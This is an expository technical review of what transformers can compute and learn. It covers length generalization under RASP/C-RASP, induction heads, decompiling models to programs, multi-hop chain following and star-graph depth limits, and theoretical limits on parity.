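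"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if one program solves the task at every length, that program is short when written in RASP-L, and the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it. The need for varied data showed up in models that learned to count from one number to another. They generalized to about twice the training length, but not when every training sequence had the same length.

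The conjecture also suggested how to make a hard task easier. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last digits. Writing the answer backwards, with labels that pair up matching digits, gives a much shorter program. Most models trained this way on more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. Models trained with the same labels but the answer in the usual order failed on those carries.

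Zhou and colleagues call their conjecture "phenomenological", meaning that they use it to predict behavior and do not claim that the trained weights resemble the program. They also never fully formalized RASP-L, which makes it hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program.

C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, is precise enough for such proofs. Its basic operation counts how many positions so far meet a condition, and a program can add, subtract and compare these counts. A program can compute majority with one comparison, between the number of 1s and the number of 0s. From here on, this report uses "C-RASP" for a later extension that adds limited information about position. Programs in the extended version can also test for repeating patterns in position, such as whether a position is even, and look back a fixed distance.

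Here is a C-RASP program for finding the token that followed an earlier, unique occurrence of the current token. $Q_a(i)$ means that position i holds token a:

$$\mathrm{PRED}_a(i) := Q_a(i-1)$$

$$\mathrm{PAIR}_{ab}(i) := \#\big[j \le i\big]\,\big(Q_b(j) \wedge \mathrm{PRED}_a(j)\big) \ge 1$$

$$\mathrm{NEXT}_b(i) := \bigvee_a \big(Q_a(i) \wedge \mathrm{PAIR}_{ab}(i)\big)$$

The first line acts as a previous-token head. The second records whether the pair ab has appeared, and the third predicts b if it has and the current token is a. Repeating this step copies a string of distinct tokens.

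The program needs a separate line for every pair of tokens, so the vocabulary has to be fixed. A string of distinct tokens cannot be longer than the vocabulary, so "every length" in this task can only mean every length up to the vocabulary size. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C*-RASP, and a form of the theory in which the vocabulary can grow with the input.

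### The theorem and the experiments

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves part of the conjecture for an idealized learner. For each n, the learner considers transformers that have room for n tokens and are correct on every input up to length n/2. It picks one of the simplest, where complexity includes the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights and attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program can solve the task, then for every n above some N₀, any transformer the learner picks is correct on all inputs up to length n.

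The proof works by eliminating wrong algorithms. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some input length. Once the training inputs include that length, the learner rejects that algorithm. The theorem gives no value for N₀, and it assumes that the learner fits every short input perfectly, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

Huang and colleagues also proved that no C-RASP program copies arbitrary strings. Suppose Alice holds the first N tokens of an input and Bob holds the rest. A C-RASP program uses a fixed number of counts, and each of Alice's counts is between 0 and N, so she can tell Bob everything he needs in about C log N bits, for some constant C. But to copy a random string of N bits, she must send all N bits, which is more than C log N when N is large enough.

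This argument may exclude very little at practical lengths. With only 20 counts of up to 50, at 6 bits each, Alice can send 120 bits, more than enough for a 50-bit string.

For copying arbitrary strings, the theorem implies only that the idealized learner needs ever more complex transformers as the inputs get longer. It does not show that a trained model must fail when no program exists. The evidence that real models fail comes from experiments. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150, using eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize). They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Models generalized on the tasks and languages with programs and failed on the rest. The researchers chose each architecture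 partly for its accuracy up to length 100, so the successes show that some configuration generalizes, though others may not.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) compares C-RASP with older classes, including AC0 and TC0, and finds that none of them predicts generalization nearly as well.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute N₀, the length that training inputs must reach, from the size of a C-RASP program. Even programs with two nested levels of counting can encode whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no algorithm can decide in general. For a smaller fragment of C-RASP, equivalent to transformers with fixed precision, training inputs of exponential length are enough and sometimes necessary. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer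 Transformers* (2026) concludes that C-RASP is too broad for numerical guarantees.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an apparent counterexample to the conjecture. The task is to recognize strings with an even number of a's but no more than k of them. A C-RASP program can do this by listing the allowed counts, yet transformers fail to generalize even at k = 50. The paper attributes this failure to the program's size, which grows with k, because the number of training examples that guarantees success grows exponentially with program size. Checking only that a string has more than k a's takes a program whose size grows with log k, and models learn this task much more easily. This explanation reconciles the failure with the conjecture, which applies only to tasks that short programs can solve.

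A short program may still be hard to learn. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random initial weights mixes many computations, so there is no strong reason to expect training to find the short program.

### Testing the theory on pretrained models

Large language models have seen far more varied text than these small models, so they might have learned to copy and retrieve in ways that C-RASP does not describe. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten tasks in *Born a Transformer*. In six, the model sees a string followed by a query token, and must return the token just to the left or right of where the query appeared in the string. The query may appear once, or several times with the first or last occurrence specified. In the other four, the model copies a string forwards or backwards, with or without repeated tokens.

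Six of the ten tasks have a C-RASP program. The exceptions are copying with repeats, in either direction, and retrieving from the last occurrence of the query. Because attention only reaches backwards, a program can check at each position whether the token has appeared before, which identifies the first occurrence, but not whether it will appear again.

Sanford and colleagues used the task of retrieving the token to the right of the last occurrence for their one-layer theorem, and their small two-layer construction solves it. An architecture can therefore express this task at every length, even though C-RASP predicts that training will not find a solution that generalizes to longer inputs.

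Veitsman and colleagues used strings of 10 to 50 tokens to prompt four open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion), as well as versions trained to follow instructions. They then fine-tuned an older model, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), on each task with inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens.

| Task | C-RASP program | Prompted models, up to 50 tokens | Fine-tuned GPT-2, 101–200 tokens |
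|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve next to a unique token | Yes | Right better than left | Perfect |
| Retrieve next to the first occurrence | Yes | Poor, right better than left | Perfect |
| Retrieve next to the last occurrence | No | Poor, right better than left | Accuracy falls |
| Copy distinct tokens | Yes | Forwards better than backwards | Perfect |
| Copy with repeats | No | Forwards near perfect, backwards worse | Accuracy falls |

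The prompted models depart from the theory in several ways. C-RASP treats retrieval to the left and to the right alike, since swapping two letters in the last line of the program reverses its direction, but every model was better at retrieving to the right. The models also did poorly at retrieving from the first occurrence, even though a C-RASP program exists for that task. No C-RASP program exists for forward copying with repeats, yet the models did it almost perfectly.

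The last result is consistent with the impossibility proof, which concerns unlimited lengths. The model could also handle the repeats by matching more than one previous token. If the strings were drawn at random from the 62 letters and digits, about three quarters of 50-character strings would have no repeated pair of adjacent characters, and almost none would have a repeated triple. A head that matches the last three characters would then copy almost every string correctly.

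To make repeats harder to avoid, Veitsman and colleagues had the models copy scrambled pseudo-Latin passages of about 500 tokens, with some words and sentences repeated. They called a token ambiguous if more than one token followed it in the passage. Almost every copying error began at an ambiguous token. In one example, a model reached "magnam", which should have ended the sentence, and continued with "velit", which had followed "magnam" earlier.

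One would expect this pattern from an induction head with two possible matches. Its strength is hard to judge without knowing how many positions hold ambiguous tokens. These made up about 45% of the distinct tokens in a passage, but each occurs at least twice, so their share of positions is probably higher. The same models copied 500-token extracts from recent research papers without a mistake, even though many words in ordinary English also have several successors. Ambiguity alone is evidently not enough to cause an error, and the meaning of the text probably helps the models copy it.

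After fine-tuning, the results matched the theory on all ten tasks. The gap between left and right largely disappeared, which suggests that pretraining had caused it. But the researchers tested only one model, with a 200-token limit, and counted only runs that fit the training data perfectly. They leave open whether such limits matter for models trained on very long inputs.

In their experiments with small models, transformers with rotary position encoding, which many modern language models use, did not generalize perfectly when trained directly to copy distinct tokens, although a program for this task exists. Models trained on single retrieval steps did generalize, and running them repeatedly produced correct copies. A transformer of this type can therefore have weights that solve the task, but direct training did not find them.

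### Induction and anti-induction heads

The left-right asymmetry plausibly comes from the circuits the models learn. Copying backwards requires what Veitsman and colleagues call an anti-induction head. This head attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token, where a previous-token head has already stored the token that preceded it, and copies that stored token. This circuit is no more complicated than the ordinary induction circuit, but it is rarely useful for predicting text.

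To test whether models use both circuits, the researchers removed one type of head at a time by patching attention activations. When they removed induction heads, accuracy fell sharply on forward copying but barely changed on backward copying, and removing anti-induction heads had the opposite effect. Fine-tuning on forward copying strengthened the induction heads, and fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads. In these fine-tuned models, removing the heads relevant to the task reduced accuracy to zero.

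The C-RASP analysis correctly predicted that both circuits are possible and that a model can learn either. It could not predict which one pretraining would favor, because that depends on the training text. The symmetry of the programs therefore did not imply that pretrained models would have equally strong heads of both types.

### Turning a trained transformer into a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, looked for the programs inside small models they trained with the GPT-2 design. They converted each model into a program in D-RASP, a new dialect that keeps softmax attention. With rounded numbers, a restriction on the weights and no position variable, D-RASP can compute exactly the same functions as the original, counting-only C-RASP.

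The conversion begins by rewriting the model exactly. Let $t_i$ and $p_i$ be vectors that mark the token and position at place i with a single 1, and let E and P hold the model's codes for tokens and positions. The attention score between places i and j in the first layer then splits into four terms:

$$\begin{aligned}(E t_i + P p_i)^\top Q^\top K (E t_j + P p_j) ={}& t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j + t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_j \\ &+ p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j + p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_j\end{aligned}$$

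Each matrix in brackets has rows and columns labeled by tokens or positions, so a person can read off, for instance, how strongly one token attends to another. Each term becomes a *select* line. Later layers work the same way, with a separate variable for every path through the heads in earlier layers. The rewriting is exact only if a fixed rescaling can replace layer normalization.

The resulting program is too long to read, so the next step removes everything not needed to produce the output. The method trains gates to keep as few connections as possible while staying close to the original model's predictions, and it replaces the other connections with learned constants. It then tries to replace the remaining matrices and feed-forward blocks with simple operations from a library, such as "attend to the same token" or "attend one position back". In the published programs, this worked for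 34% of the *select* operations and 19% of the feed-forward operations, and the researchers interpreted the others by inspection.

An extraction counts as successful if the program and the model agree on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 tokens. They agree on an input if they make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. Because the program is compared with the model's answers rather than the correct answers, a program that solves the task perfectly would not match a model that makes many mistakes.

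When a model with two layers and one head per layer copies distinct tokens, its program has six lines. Suppose the input is 14 23 6 9 and the model has just written 23.

1. Select the position immediately before each position.
2. Store the token found there in a variable, a1. At the original 6, a1 is 23.
3. Select positions where a1 equals the current token. The current token is 23, so this selects the original 6.
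4. Retrieve the token at the selected position, 6, into a variable, a2.
5. Turn a2 directly into a score for each possible next token.
6. Add a fixed preference for the end marker, which wins when nothing else has a high score, and output the prediction.

A special case in the matching steps retrieves the first token of the string when copying begins. The program is the induction circuit. This time the researchers did not have to know what they were looking for, although the library contained the two matching operations.

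The largest reduction came from a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string. Pruning cut its exact translation from 16,201,616 lines to three. The translation was so long because the model has four heads per layer and each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 at the input to 2,000 on entering the last layer. Comparing every pair of those 2,000 variables in four heads takes 16 million lines. The three remaining lines average the tokens seen so far with equal weights, use the resulting frequencies as scores, and output the prediction. This is the one-head recipe for majority, extended to more than two symbols. A one-layer model for the same task began with 56 lines and ended with the same three.

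Models generalized to longer inputs on eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and the method extracted programs for all eight. It failed on the other three, which were parity, addition and copying with repeats. Models generalized on 14 of the 17 regular languages, and the method extracted programs for nine of those 14 and for none of the other three. It also recovered a counting program for nested brackets.

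These results are good evidence that small transformers often run short programs when they generalize, since it would be surprising for 16 million lines to reduce to the expected three by accident. However, the learned constants and refitted feed-forward blocks give the extracted program some freedom that the original model did not have, and a 90% match can leave up to a tenth of inputs unexplained.

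### When no program comes out

A failed extraction is much weaker evidence. The method failed on five languages for which the models generalized, each time because replacing layer normalization with a fixed rescaling changed the model's predictions too much. One of these languages consists of brackets nested at most three deep. The method succeeded at depths 2, 4 and 12, and changing one constant in a known C-RASP program for depth 4 gives a program for depth 3. The depth-3 model was also perfect at every length tested. It may well run a similar program that depends on layer normalization, or it may do something else.

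Another of the five requires the model to check that the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Huang, Yang and colleagues had proved that no C-RASP program can do this, and their transformers failed to generalize. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained a transformer that made no errors on test strings up to length 150, but they suspect that the test was too easy. If so, the model uses a method that works on typical strings but fails on harder ones, and the failed extraction is what one would expect from the proof.

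Some decompilations fail because the program has to reproduce the model's mistakes. Six models were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but performed poorly at 101 to 150. When Huang, Bakalova and colleagues compared program and model only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, three of the six became decompilable. The original criterion had missed that these three had a simple description at the lengths where they worked. For the other three, fixing the rescaling still eliminated nearly all agreement with the model.

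The link between generalizing and having an extractable program also looks weaker when training is repeated with different random seeds. On strings in which each pair of neighboring tokens is unique, all ten copying models generalized, but programs could be extracted from only seven. On a task that interleaves three majority problems, none of the ten models generalized, yet programs could be extracted from two.

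Huang, Bakalova and colleagues describe their method's failures on non-generalizing models as an insight about transformers, and suggest that such models rely on tangled heuristics. That may be true of the three models the method failed on even at short lengths. But the method can only find programs that survive fixed rescaling and heavy pruning, so a failure could mean either that the model has no short program or that its program has another form. An impossibility proof can rule out a program, as it does for copying arbitrary strings at every length. There is no such proof for the depth-3 bracket model, and finding out what that model does would require a method that leaves layer normalization in place.

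## Following chains of links: multi-hop questions and path finding

Induction and copying repeat a single lookup, but many questions need several lookups in a row, each starting from the result of the last. Suppose a prompt states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on 15 April 1771. To give the birthday of Frédéric's father, a model must first find the father and then the date. This is function composition, the computation of f(g(x)), where g takes a person to their father and f takes a person to their birthday.

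Eight layers can be enough to follow a chain of 64 links, although it would seem to take at least 64 if every lookup had to wait for the one before it.

### Two ways to follow a chain

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, extended the induction task to chains of any length. For a token $x_i$ at position i, let find(i) be the position just after the most recent earlier occurrence of the same token:

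$$\mathrm{find}(i) = \max\{\, j \le i : x_{j-1} = x_i \,\}$$

The k-hop task is to apply find k times and output the token at the position it reaches. In the string b a e b c a b e b d e a, the last token is a, at position 12. The most recent earlier a is at position 6, and position 7 holds b, so the one-hop answer is b. From position 7, the most recent earlier b is at position 4, and position 5 holds c, so the two-hop answer is c. There is no earlier c, so the chain ends.

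The obvious mechanism follows one link per layer. A previous-token head in the first layer prepares the keys, and the final position then does one induction lookup in each later layer. Following k links this way takes k + 1 layers.

The alternative makes every position work at once. In the second layer, each position finds its own link, so position 12 now points to 7 and position 7 points to 5. In the third layer, each position reads the pointer stored at the place it points to. Position 12 looks at position 7, finds a 5 there, and so points two links back. The next layer extends every pointer to four links, and the one after that to eight. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with one head per layer and vectors of constant length can solve the k-hop task this way in $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers. (The associative scan, which speeds up the composition of permutations,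 is a close relative.)

| Links in the chain | Layers, one link per layer | Layers, doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 64 | 65 | 8 |

An experimenter can tell these mechanisms apart. If a model follows one link per layer, its final position holds the third link after layer 4. With doubling, that position holds the first, second, fourth and eighth links but never the third. Doubling also depends on computation at other positions, so patching those positions should change the answer.

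### What the proofs rule out

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, who use the Chopin question as an example, proved that a single layer cannot compose two functions over a large enough set of people. The prompt lists the values of g and f for n people and then asks for f(g(x)). A layer with H heads, d numbers per head and p bits of precision must get some prompts wrong if

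$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n.$$

The proof is a communication argument like the one for induction heads. The player who holds f does not know which of its values the answer depends on, so they have to send the whole function.

Unlike most impossibility results, this one also limits average accuracy. If the left side falls short of the right by R bits, the layer gets at least a fraction $R / (3 n \log_2 n)$ of random questions wrong. For one layer the size of GPT-2 small's, at 16 bits per number, the left side is 12,480. The theorem then takes effect at about 1,200 people, more than would fit in GPT-2's 1,024-token window. With 10,000 people, the layer would be wrong at least 30% of the time.

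For deeper models, Sanford and colleagues compared transformers with massively parallel computation, a model in which many machines with small memories exchange messages in rounds. These machines can simulate an L-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to L, as long as the transformer is narrow compared with its input. A well-known conjecture holds that the machines need a number of rounds proportional to log n to tell a single cycle of n nodes from two cycles of n/2 nodes each. If the conjecture is true, a transformer needs a number of layers proportional to log k for the k-hop task, so doubling is close to the best possible. The result assumes that the number of heads times the vector length grows more slowly than k, and that k grows as a power of the input length, at most its square root.

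The conjecture was still unproved in December 2025, when *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) explained why a proof would be hard to find. Showing that even one problem in P needs a number of rounds that grows with the input size would separate P from NC1. The lower bound on depth therefore depends on an unproved conjecture, just as the argument about permutations depends on TC0 ≠ NC1.

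Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, avoided relying on conjectures by choosing a task where doubling doesn't work. Their prompt describes L functions, each of which takes two inputs, the result of the previous function and an extra value from the query. Because the query comes at the end of the prompt, the positions that describe the functions have no access to the values that decide which links matter, so they cannot join links in advance. Chen and colleagues proved that narrow models cannot do this task with L layers but can with L + 1. If positions could also attend to later ones, as in the encoder models once common for classifying text, about log L layers would be enough.

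How narrow the model must be depends on the prompt length n. The theorem requires

$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

which for two layers is the 256th root of n. With GPT-2 small's heads, the left side is 12,288, so the theorem applies only to prompts whose length in tokens is a number with more than a thousand digits. The proof establishes that extra depth can be indispensable. It excludes no mechanism in any model that anyone could build, and at practical sizes only experiments can show how a network follows a chain.

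### What small trained models do

Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on the k-hop task, using strings of 100 tokens, an alphabet of four letters and values of k from 0 to 16. Four layers were enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, as the construction predicts. A six-layer model that followed one link per layer would stop at 5 hops, so accuracy at 16 hops alone rules out that mechanism. The attention patterns also matched intermediate pointers from the construction, but the main evidence for doubling is that the hop limit doubles with each added layer.

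In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model with one head per layer to find paths in random binary trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's edges, a goal leaf and the root, and the model writes the path from the root to the goal. To choose each step, it has to work out within one forward pass which child leads to the goal. The model found the whole path in 99.7% of unseen trees.

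In the first layer, the head copies each edge's parent onto the position of its child. A linear probe at the child's position could then recover the whole edge with a perfect F1 score of 1.00, up from 0.11 before that layer. The final position also receives the goal. In each later layer, the head at the final position attends to the edge whose child is the current node and copies its parent, which moves the search one step up the tree. Five of these heads in a row can move it up five edges. Brinkmann and colleagues call them deduction heads, and they do the same job as the anti-induction heads that copy strings backwards.

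The researchers tested this hypothesis with causal scrubbing, a strict kind of patching that swaps activations which should mean the same thing if the hypothesis is right. For example, if the head in layer 4 writes the node three edges above the goal, its output on another tree with the same node in that position should work equally well. These swaps preserved nearly all of the model's performance when the goal was up to five edges away, which is strong evidence that the model follows one link per layer.

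The model also did well on more distant goals by using other positions. It copies other nodes into positions whose own tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and climbs from those nodes at the same time as from the goal. The last layers then join the partial paths. A probe on these positions after layer 4 recovered the predicted partial paths with an F1 score of 0.93. When the researchers replaced these activations with ones from another tree, the model's predictions barely changed for goals up to five edges away but became much worse beyond that.

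The causal mask may explain why the model needs spare positions. Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed prompts that list edges from the leaves up to the root, so each edge comes before the one above it and its position cannot attend to that later edge. Doubling at the edge positions would therefore fail when climbing the tree. In their worked example, the spare positions are the 39th and 44th, which come after nearly all the edges and can attend to most of the tree.

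The model also has a cruder method. Its last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children and lower the scores of leaves, which favors children that have children of their own. Probes in the last layer identified the children with an F1 score of 0.98. On long paths, which have few side branches in these trees, this method often selects the correct child.

The model can follow paths longer than five edges because it uses several positions. A researcher who had found the deduction heads and counted layers would have wrongly predicted failure beyond five edges, because that count applies to only one position.

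Saparov and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found a more systematic form of path merging. In their small models, the activations for each node represent a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets, so the distance covered can grow exponentially with the number of layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* contains a construction with the same kind of growth, in which $k$ layers cover $1 + 2^{k-3}$ links for any $k \ge 3$, or 33 links with eight layers. But Saparov and colleagues' models had more trouble learning to search as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not solve the problem.

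### Links stored in the weights

In all of these tasks, the prompt contains the links. When a language model answers from memory, the links are in its weights, and it cannot use doubling because the prompt has no positions for the intermediate entities. For example, in a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", no position stands for John Lennon. Unless training stored the combined fact directly, the model must identify him before it can look up his spouse.

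In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues (2024) found this order inside language models. Early layers identified the intermediate person, and only later layers found the answer. They suspected that some failures occur because the second lookup starts in layers that no longer have access to the necessary fact. To test this, they took an activation from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one and let the model continue. In some settings, a suitable insertion corrected more than half of the wrong answers. In these models, the number of layers is a poor measure of how many links the model can follow, because a layer helps only if it can retrieve the next fact.

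*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Sohee Yang and colleagues, 2024) also found that the second lookup was the weak point. There was substantial evidence that models perform the first lookup, and it grew stronger with model size. The evidence for the second lookup was moderate and didn't grow with model size.

Recent models can follow longer chains. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without ...*, tested two OpenAI models on 24 questions without letting them write out their reasoning. One question requires a model to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra answered it correctly every time and GPT-5.6 Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra's accuracy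 fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra was right only 20% of the time. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, but its questions were newly written, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the answers.

### The Depth Ceiling experiments

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked how long a chain models can learn to follow when training rewards only the final answer. They used star graphs, in which several branches, each with m nodes, extend from a central source. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the source and a target at the end of one branch. The model must output the first node on that branch. Since all branches have the same length and shape, a model can beat chance only by tracing the connection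 between target and source. The researchers left out m = 2 because a single lookup solves it.

They trained each model on one value of m at a time, with between 2 and 10 branches. A model passed a given depth if it beat chance by a clear margin for at least one number of branches.

| Model | Method | Greatest depth passed |
|---|---|---|
| 8-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
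| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three worked examples in the prompt | 7 |

Without the examples, GPT-5.4 reached depth 5. Its score may underestimate what it could learn, because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for it. Larger models handled many branches much better. The small transformer failed with 10 branches even at depth 3, where every fine-tuned language model succeeded. But going from 1.6 million parameters to GPT-4o added only two steps of depth.

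Attention patterns in the small transformer suggest that it works backwards from the target, like the tree model. When it succeeded with three or more branches, the final position attended mostly to edges along the correct path, near the target in early layers and nearer the source in later ones. When it failed, attention spread evenly over the branches. Xu and colleagues did not patch these activations, so the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the one in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model.

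Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned only on five-step graphs, also did better than chance on eight-step graphs. Yet models trained on six, seven or eight steps never rose above chance. On graphs that were too deep for them, the fine-tuned models often named a later node on the correct branch instead of its first node. For Qwen2.5-7B, such answers made up 95% of all errors. We would expect these errors from a model that traces the path back from the target and stops too early.

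### Whether architecture or training sets the ceiling

The small transformer's eight layers should be enough for more than three steps. Even if it used the first layer to prepare the edges and followed only one link in each of the others, it could follow seven links. Xu and colleagues also tried models with 16 and 32 layers, more heads and longer vectors, but none learned to solve four-step graphs. This suggests that a shortage of layers did not cause the failure.

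The training curves suggest another cause. Every model that learned anything first learned to name any neighbor of the source, which gives chance accuracy. On graphs it eventually solved, accuracy then jumped abruptly to nearly 100%. On the others, the small transformer began to memorize the training graphs. With this kind of training, a model that traces three of four links gives no more right answers than one that traces none, so gradient descent gets little signal from partial progress.

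Changing only the training raises the limit. Saparov and colleagues trained small models on a mix of shallow and deep problems, and Xu and colleagues report that these models became nearly perfect at searches of at least 15 steps. The k-hop models had also trained on both short and long chains, and the tree model had seen goals at many distances. Easy cases can teach a model to follow one link, and longer chains then only require repeating that step.

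Xu and colleagues also taught the small transformer to write out the path from target to source, then removed the written steps one at a time. The model then solved six-step graphs without writing anything, so its architecture can express a solution at that depth. This worked only with two branches, where a model can check one branch and infer the answer by elimination. With more branches, the method failed beyond three steps, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the model's limited capacity.

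When allowed to write out the path, fine-tuned language models learned to solve 20-step graphs within about 20 training updates, so the task itself is evidently easy to learn. This result does not show that a model could do 20 steps in a single forward pass, because the model gets another pass for each node it writes.

Together, the experiments suggest that training causes the three-to-five-step limit on discovery. The eight-step limit on running a learned strategy is harder to explain. It may reflect how many layers the learned algorithm happens to use. Testing this would require patching experiments on the fine-tuned models.

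Newer results cast some doubt on Xu and colleagues' view that the limitation was unlikely to disappear abruptly in the most capable models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra, without written reasoning, answered all 1,000 questions in a lookup task with up to ten hops, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. Plain lookup may be easier than a star graph, where links from the source lead into every branch. Nobody appears to have published Astra's results on star graphs.

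The number of layers probably does not account for this progress. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that the computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is at most about twice as deep as in GPT-4. Yet in the post's own tests on chains of arithmetic, Astra handled about seven times as many steps as GPT-4 before its accuracy fell to 50%. Statistical tricks explain part of this lead. On variants designed to defeat the most obvious tricks, every model did worse, but Astra still beat the others by a factor of about three. If Pachocki's figure measures the longest path through the whole computation, Astra must be using its layers far more effectively, which would again point to training. But the post also describes designs that feed activations from late in one token's computation into an early stage of the next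 token's. In such a model, the serial path could grow with the length of the text. OpenAI has not disclosed whether Astra works this way.

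## Parity: a function transformers can compute but rarely learn

Models trained to find paths often learn less than their layers allow. The same gap appears in a much simpler task, parity, which is deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s. A machine with two states can solve it by switching state at every 1, and recurrent networks learn it easily. Theorists have proved that transformers can compute parity under some assumptions and cannot under others, but neither kind of result predicts what transformers learn in training.

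### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function f at a string x is the number of single-token changes that flip the answer. If $x^{\oplus i}$ is x with its i-th bit flipped, then

$$s(x,f) = \#\{\, i : f(x^{\oplus i}) \neq f(x) \,\}, \qquad as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} s(x,f).$$

The second quantity is the average sensitivity over all strings of length n. For parity, changing any bit flips the answer, so both quantities equal n. A function that returns the first bit has sensitivity 1. Majority lies in between. Among strings of 1,001 bits, only about 5% are balanced enough for changing one bit to flip the answer. In each of those, 501 of the bits have this effect, so the average is about 25.

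High sensitivity also means that a partial solution is no more accurate than guessing. A function that ignores even one bit, such as one that counts only 49 of 50, agrees with parity on exactly half of all strings, because flipping the ignored bit changes the parity but not the function's output.

### Hahn's two results

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves one result about parity for hard attention and another for soft attention. The hard attention result shows that fixing a small share of the tokens, say 1%, can make a transformer ignore nearly all the rest. Suppose a head attends to the first 1 in the string. If the string begins with a 1, the head attends there whatever follows. Hahn chooses tokens that fix where the first layer's heads attend, then repeats the argument for each later layer. The output then depends on at most a fixed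 number c of the free tokens, however long the string is. In a long enough string, there is therefore a free token that the output does not depend on, and the transformer gets parity right only half the time.

However, the bound on c is enormous. If activations depend on c tokens before a layer, they can depend on up to $c(2^c kH + 1)$ tokens after it under the proof's bound, where H is the number of heads and k is a constant that has to be large. Even with k = H = 1, three layers take c from 1 to 3, then 27, then 3.6 billion. The proof therefore rules out nothing at practical input lengths once a model has three layers.

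Ordinary transformers use soft attention, which can average over every token. Suppose a head attends equally to 1,000 tokens. It outputs 0.500 if 500 of them are 1s and 0.501 if 501 are. The parity flips, but the output changes by only 0.001. The rest of the network needs a slope of 2,000 to turn that change into a switch from −1 to +1, and the required slope doubles when the input length doubles. With fixed weights and smooth operations, the slope has a maximum.

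Uneven attention does not solve the problem. If all scores lie between −A and A, no token gets a weight above $e^{2A}/(n-1)$, which is 0.0074 for A = 1 and n = 1,000. With A = 3.5, a head could give one token about half the weight, but the other 999 would share the rest, and parity depends on every token.

Hahn carried this estimate through all the layers and proved that changing one token moves the final activation by at most a constant times 1/n, where the constant depends on the weights and the number of layers. As strings get longer, the model's predictions after odd and even numbers of 1s become nearly identical, and its cross-entropy, a measure of error that penalizes low confidence, rises to chance level.

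This second result limits how confident a model can be, but not how accurate it can be. For example, if a model gives "odd" a probability of 50.01% on odd strings and 49.99% on even ones, its more probable answer is always correct. Hahn noted that proving limits for soft attention as strong as those for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

### The Chiang and Cholak construction

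In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a two-layer transformer that recognizes parity at every input length. The input has length n, including a start token at position 0. The encoding of position i contains i/n and a number that is +1 if i is even and −1 if i is odd.

In the first layer, one head attends equally to all positions. It outputs k/n, the share of tokens that are 1s, and 1/n, the share that are start tokens. The feed-forward block at position i then computes

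$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\max(0,\,k-i-1) - 2\max(0,\,k-i) + \max(0,\,k-i+1)\Big],$$

which equals 1/n when i = k and zero at every other position. In effect, the first layer counts the 1s and puts a flag at the position whose number equals the count.

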